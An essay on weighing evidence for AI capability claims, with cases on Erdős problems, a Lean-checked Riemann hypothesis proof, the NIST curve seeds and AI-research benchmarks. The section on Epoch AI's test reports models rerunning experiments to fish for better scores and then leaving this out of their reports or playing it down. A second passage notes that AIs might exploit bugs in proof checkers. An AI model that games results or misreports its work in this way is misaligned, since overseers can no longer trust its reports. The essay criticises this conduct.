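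Finally, the evidence may support a narrower claim than the one people are making. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that the code in about 38 of 290 cases doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers answers an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more. A reader who assumed it proved the theorem too would still have strong evidence only for the corollary, and much weaker evidence for the theorem.

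### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hard problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, a controversy began in October 2025 with a modest post about OpenAI's model GPT-5. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further, posting that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025).

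Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post.

The claim had grown bolder as it spread, but the evidence was the same ten problems. Bloom had compiled his list beforehand, so in one sense OpenAI had not chosen its own test. But "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, so a model that could search the literature well was about as likely to produce ten correct answers as one that could solve the problems itself. The answers were good evidence for the narrower claim that GPT-5 could find papers a specialist had missed.

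Weil's mistake was a reason to discount his next announcement, but it was very weak evidence of what the next model would be able to do. An executive can post something careless whether his company's models are improving quickly or slowly. Some sceptics read too much into it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier".

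Seven months later OpenAI announced that it had disproved an 80-year-old mathematical belief. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that this time the company also published supporting remarks by several outside mathematicians, including Bloom. His support carried particular weight because he had publicly rejected the earlier claim. An endorsement from an expert who is known to refuse has a much higher likelihood ratio than the 1 it would have from an expert who endorses everything.

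### Seventeen million lines of Lean

When Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, there were good reasons for doubt. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong. A Cambridge University Press preprint server had already carried *The Riemann Hypothesis is false* (2026) in February and *A Curvature-Homology Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) in June. Anthropic also had an obvious incentive. Its executives had celebrated the company's stock-market launch the day before the announcement (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

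On the other hand, Anthropic had not always presented its results as favorably as it could. In August it had described an earlier attempt, in which someone asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis and Claude proved a smaller result. Anthropic stated plainly that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself".

Alpöge released only the Lean code, without an ordinary paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer can check 17 million lines this way, which nobody could read. People still have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem and that the checking program works.

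Both requirements can fail. Xena's post gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. The Lean version is false because it allows 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Breitner recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the checking programs. Some people wondered whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the statement. He has never seen one do so without being asked, but the possibility was a reason not to rely on a single program.

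Other people had already defined what had to be proved and how to judge a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Xena had published its four questions for judging any such proof on 12 November, eight days before anyone outside could have known what they would be needed for. The questions are whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the resulting proof is valid.

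The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement, answers yes to all four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the programs have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

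Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written program found no errors. He also published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. Its November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore don't yet understand the proof, but this is no reason to doubt it, because we would expect a proof this long to be hard to understand whether or not it was correct.

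### The same doubt, different evidence

To compare the two episodes, suppose a sceptic gives each announcement a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. Suppose also that a company would make such an announcement 90% of the time if it had the real thing, and 30% of the time if it had only something it could mistake for the real thing. Each announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 3.

If GPT-5 had solved the ten problems, there might have been a 1% chance that Bloom, who kept the list, would say publicly that it hadn't. If it had not solved them, the chance might have been 50%. On these estimates, his reply has a likelihood ratio of 1/50.

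For the Riemann proof, suppose Lean's own checker would accept a true proof 90% of the time, allowing for technical problems, and a false one 0.1% of the time. Its acceptance would then multiply the odds that the proof is true by 900. Suppose also that a false proof accepted by Lean's checker would have a 1% chance of passing all the other checkers, while a true one would always pass. If the others accepted the proof too, that would multiply the odds by another 100.

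| | Erdős problems | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After the announcement | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| After the first outside evidence | 0.006% (Bloom's reply) | 73% (Lean's checker) |
| After the other checkers | – | 99.6% |

All these ratios are invented, but the conclusions don't depend much on them. Someone who initially gave GPT-5 a 10% chance instead of 0.1% would still have ended below 1% after Bloom's reply. Someone who initially gave the Riemann proof a 1 in 1,000 chance would have to believe that a false proof had at least a 1 in 370 chance of passing every check to stay below even odds. That is hard to believe when different people wrote the programs and two of the programs have been proved sound.

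The sceptic was right to doubt both announcements on the day they appeared. The Associated Press wrote on the morning of 21 November that Alpöge "claims" to have solved the problem, wording that was reasonable then but out of date later that day. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström updated his view in public on 22 November, when he answered the title question of *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) with "Probably", though he called the announcement a huge surprise.

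The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis surprised forecasters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier they had still expected the problem to last until 2035. That forecast was a reason to doubt the announcement until the proof was checked, but once the proof had passed, this evidence outweighed the forecast.

### Where the seeds came from

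The third case is a cryptographic puzzle. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and keep them secret. Each curve came from a 20-byte string called a seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had searched for seeds that gave curves it could secretly break.

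Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story of where the seeds came from, told by Jerry Solinas, who had worked at the NSA for many years. He remembered that they came from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", scrambled by a standard procedure. Solinas was in a position to know, but nobody ever found a phrase that produced the seeds.

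In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the seeds had a mundane origin. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried each batch of 20 bytes until one gave a suitable curve. The most widely used seed was the 1,842nd batch after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own program to test this. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that six clock times are enough to regenerate ten published seeds. Anyone can run the program. The seeds had been public for 26 years, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit.

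Here we can calculate the likelihood ratio. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 7,000 batches from each second would give about 440 billion candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte strings. If the explanation were wrong, the chance that any candidate would match a particular seed would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The method matched ten seeds. Even if Anthropic had tried a billion other methods first, luck could not explain the result.

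Besides the ten exact matches, the method produces about as many suitable seeds that NIST never published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the NSA skipped them. This gap is real, but the ten matches far outweigh it. A sceptic who rejects a claim over one unexplained detail should ask how the rest of the evidence could have come about if the claim were false.

The result also gives less reason to suspect a secret weakness. In 2017 two cryptographers described how the NSA might have planted one if it could have chosen from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that choosing a convenient clock time would have allowed barely 2³⁰ choices, far too few for that technique.

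His program confirms the answer, but it can't show how Claude and the ten Anthropic employees he credits divided the work. The same is true of the Riemann proof, which Häggström says Alpöge obtained through "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Both results show what people and AI can do together, so a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do alone needs other evidence, such as tests without human help.

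### When the AI writes the report

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, run by Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with the gains from SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

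Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after equal amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Reading only the models' own reports would have given a different impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which is like running 20 tests and reporting one. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report entirely. Both models described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

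A model's description of its own research deserves about as much trust as a company's press release. If a model reports success 95% of the time when it succeeds and 80% of the time when it fails, a report of success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. This unreliability matters more as AI systems do more research, because somebody has to check every result.

The test is also easy to misuse in the other direction. It compared two models with one human invention, and SDPO is presumably better than most things researchers try in a few weeks. The result is evidence against the claim that these models could carry out a whole research project alone, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they make human researchers faster, which METR measured at Anthropic that same month.

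Epoch AI also tested two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Because it had probably seen the method already, its score is poor evidence that models are getting better at inventing things. The score was still below the original SDPO's, which suggests that these systems had difficulty implementing even a known idea.

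### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

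The higher number an enthusiast can quote and the lower one a sceptic can quote largely describe the same performance. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so repetition alone would produce most of the drop. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to use these systems without supervision. A system that gets each step of a 50-step job right 97% of the time will finish without a mistake only 22% of the time, unless it detects and corrects its errors.

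The test can't show how often AI fails at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. This was a sensible way to look for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but it makes failures more common in the test than among easy questions as a whole. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images.

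Evidence of weakness also goes out of date. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports on a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about large language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had either stopped being true or become much weaker. A failure in late 2026 is strong evidence about the models that failed, but by 2028 it may be weak evidence about their successors. Evidence that AI has done something lasts better than evidence that it can't, because a proof, for example, remains valid when new models are released.

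### Are checkable tasks special?

A sceptic can accept both the proof and the seeds and still object that they are unrepresentative. In each case a computer could check the answer, which makes such tasks the easiest to train models on. Most work can't be checked this way. No program can determine whether a teacher handled a difficult class well or a manager hired the right person. If AI is about as likely to be superb at mathematics whether or not it is good at such work, then even a proof that is certainly correct has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that AI can do most jobs.

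This objection is correct, and the evidence bears on a narrower claim. But that is no reason to doubt what AI can do in mathematics, and computers can check many tasks.

In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He adds that people had named this problem as a warning sign for decades, so nobody can say that AI merely solved a famous problem that happened to suit it. That is a good answer to the charge of choosing the test afterwards, but it doesn't show that success will spread to every checkable task. Epoch AI's research task was also checkable, since a program could score each training method, and the models did badly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the proof came from an unreleased model that Epoch AI had not tested, but for now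 Epoch AI's result is a reason to test each kind of work separately.

Evidence from work that people have to judge would answer the sceptic, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) have begun to collect some in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to their own staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, though a report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be useless to the person who asked for it. In February, a colleague had tried to hand his own job over to AI. It failed every task, and he expected that to change by the end of the decade. The two trials used different tasks, so they don't measure a trend.

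A more convincing test would draw tasks at random from work an organisation has done, because choosing them by hand tends to favour those that are easy to describe and grade. Professionals and an AI system would each do every task, and experienced judges would pick the better result without knowing which came from the AI. The organisers would publish beforehand the tasks' source, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and someone other than the AI company would run the test.

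Many judgements together can be strong evidence even if individual judgements are often wrong. Suppose that judges would prefer the AI's work half the time if it were as good as the professionals', and only 20% of the time if it were clearly worse. If the AI won 20 of 40 independent comparisons, the likelihood ratio in favour of equal quality would be (0.5 ÷ 0.2)²⁰ × (0.5 ÷ 0.8)²⁰, or about 7,500. That would be enough to persuade someone who had initially given equal quality a 1 in 1,000 chance, even though no computer could have checked the answers. If the AI won only 8 of the 40, the ratio would be about 1/2,200, which would be strong evidence against equal quality.
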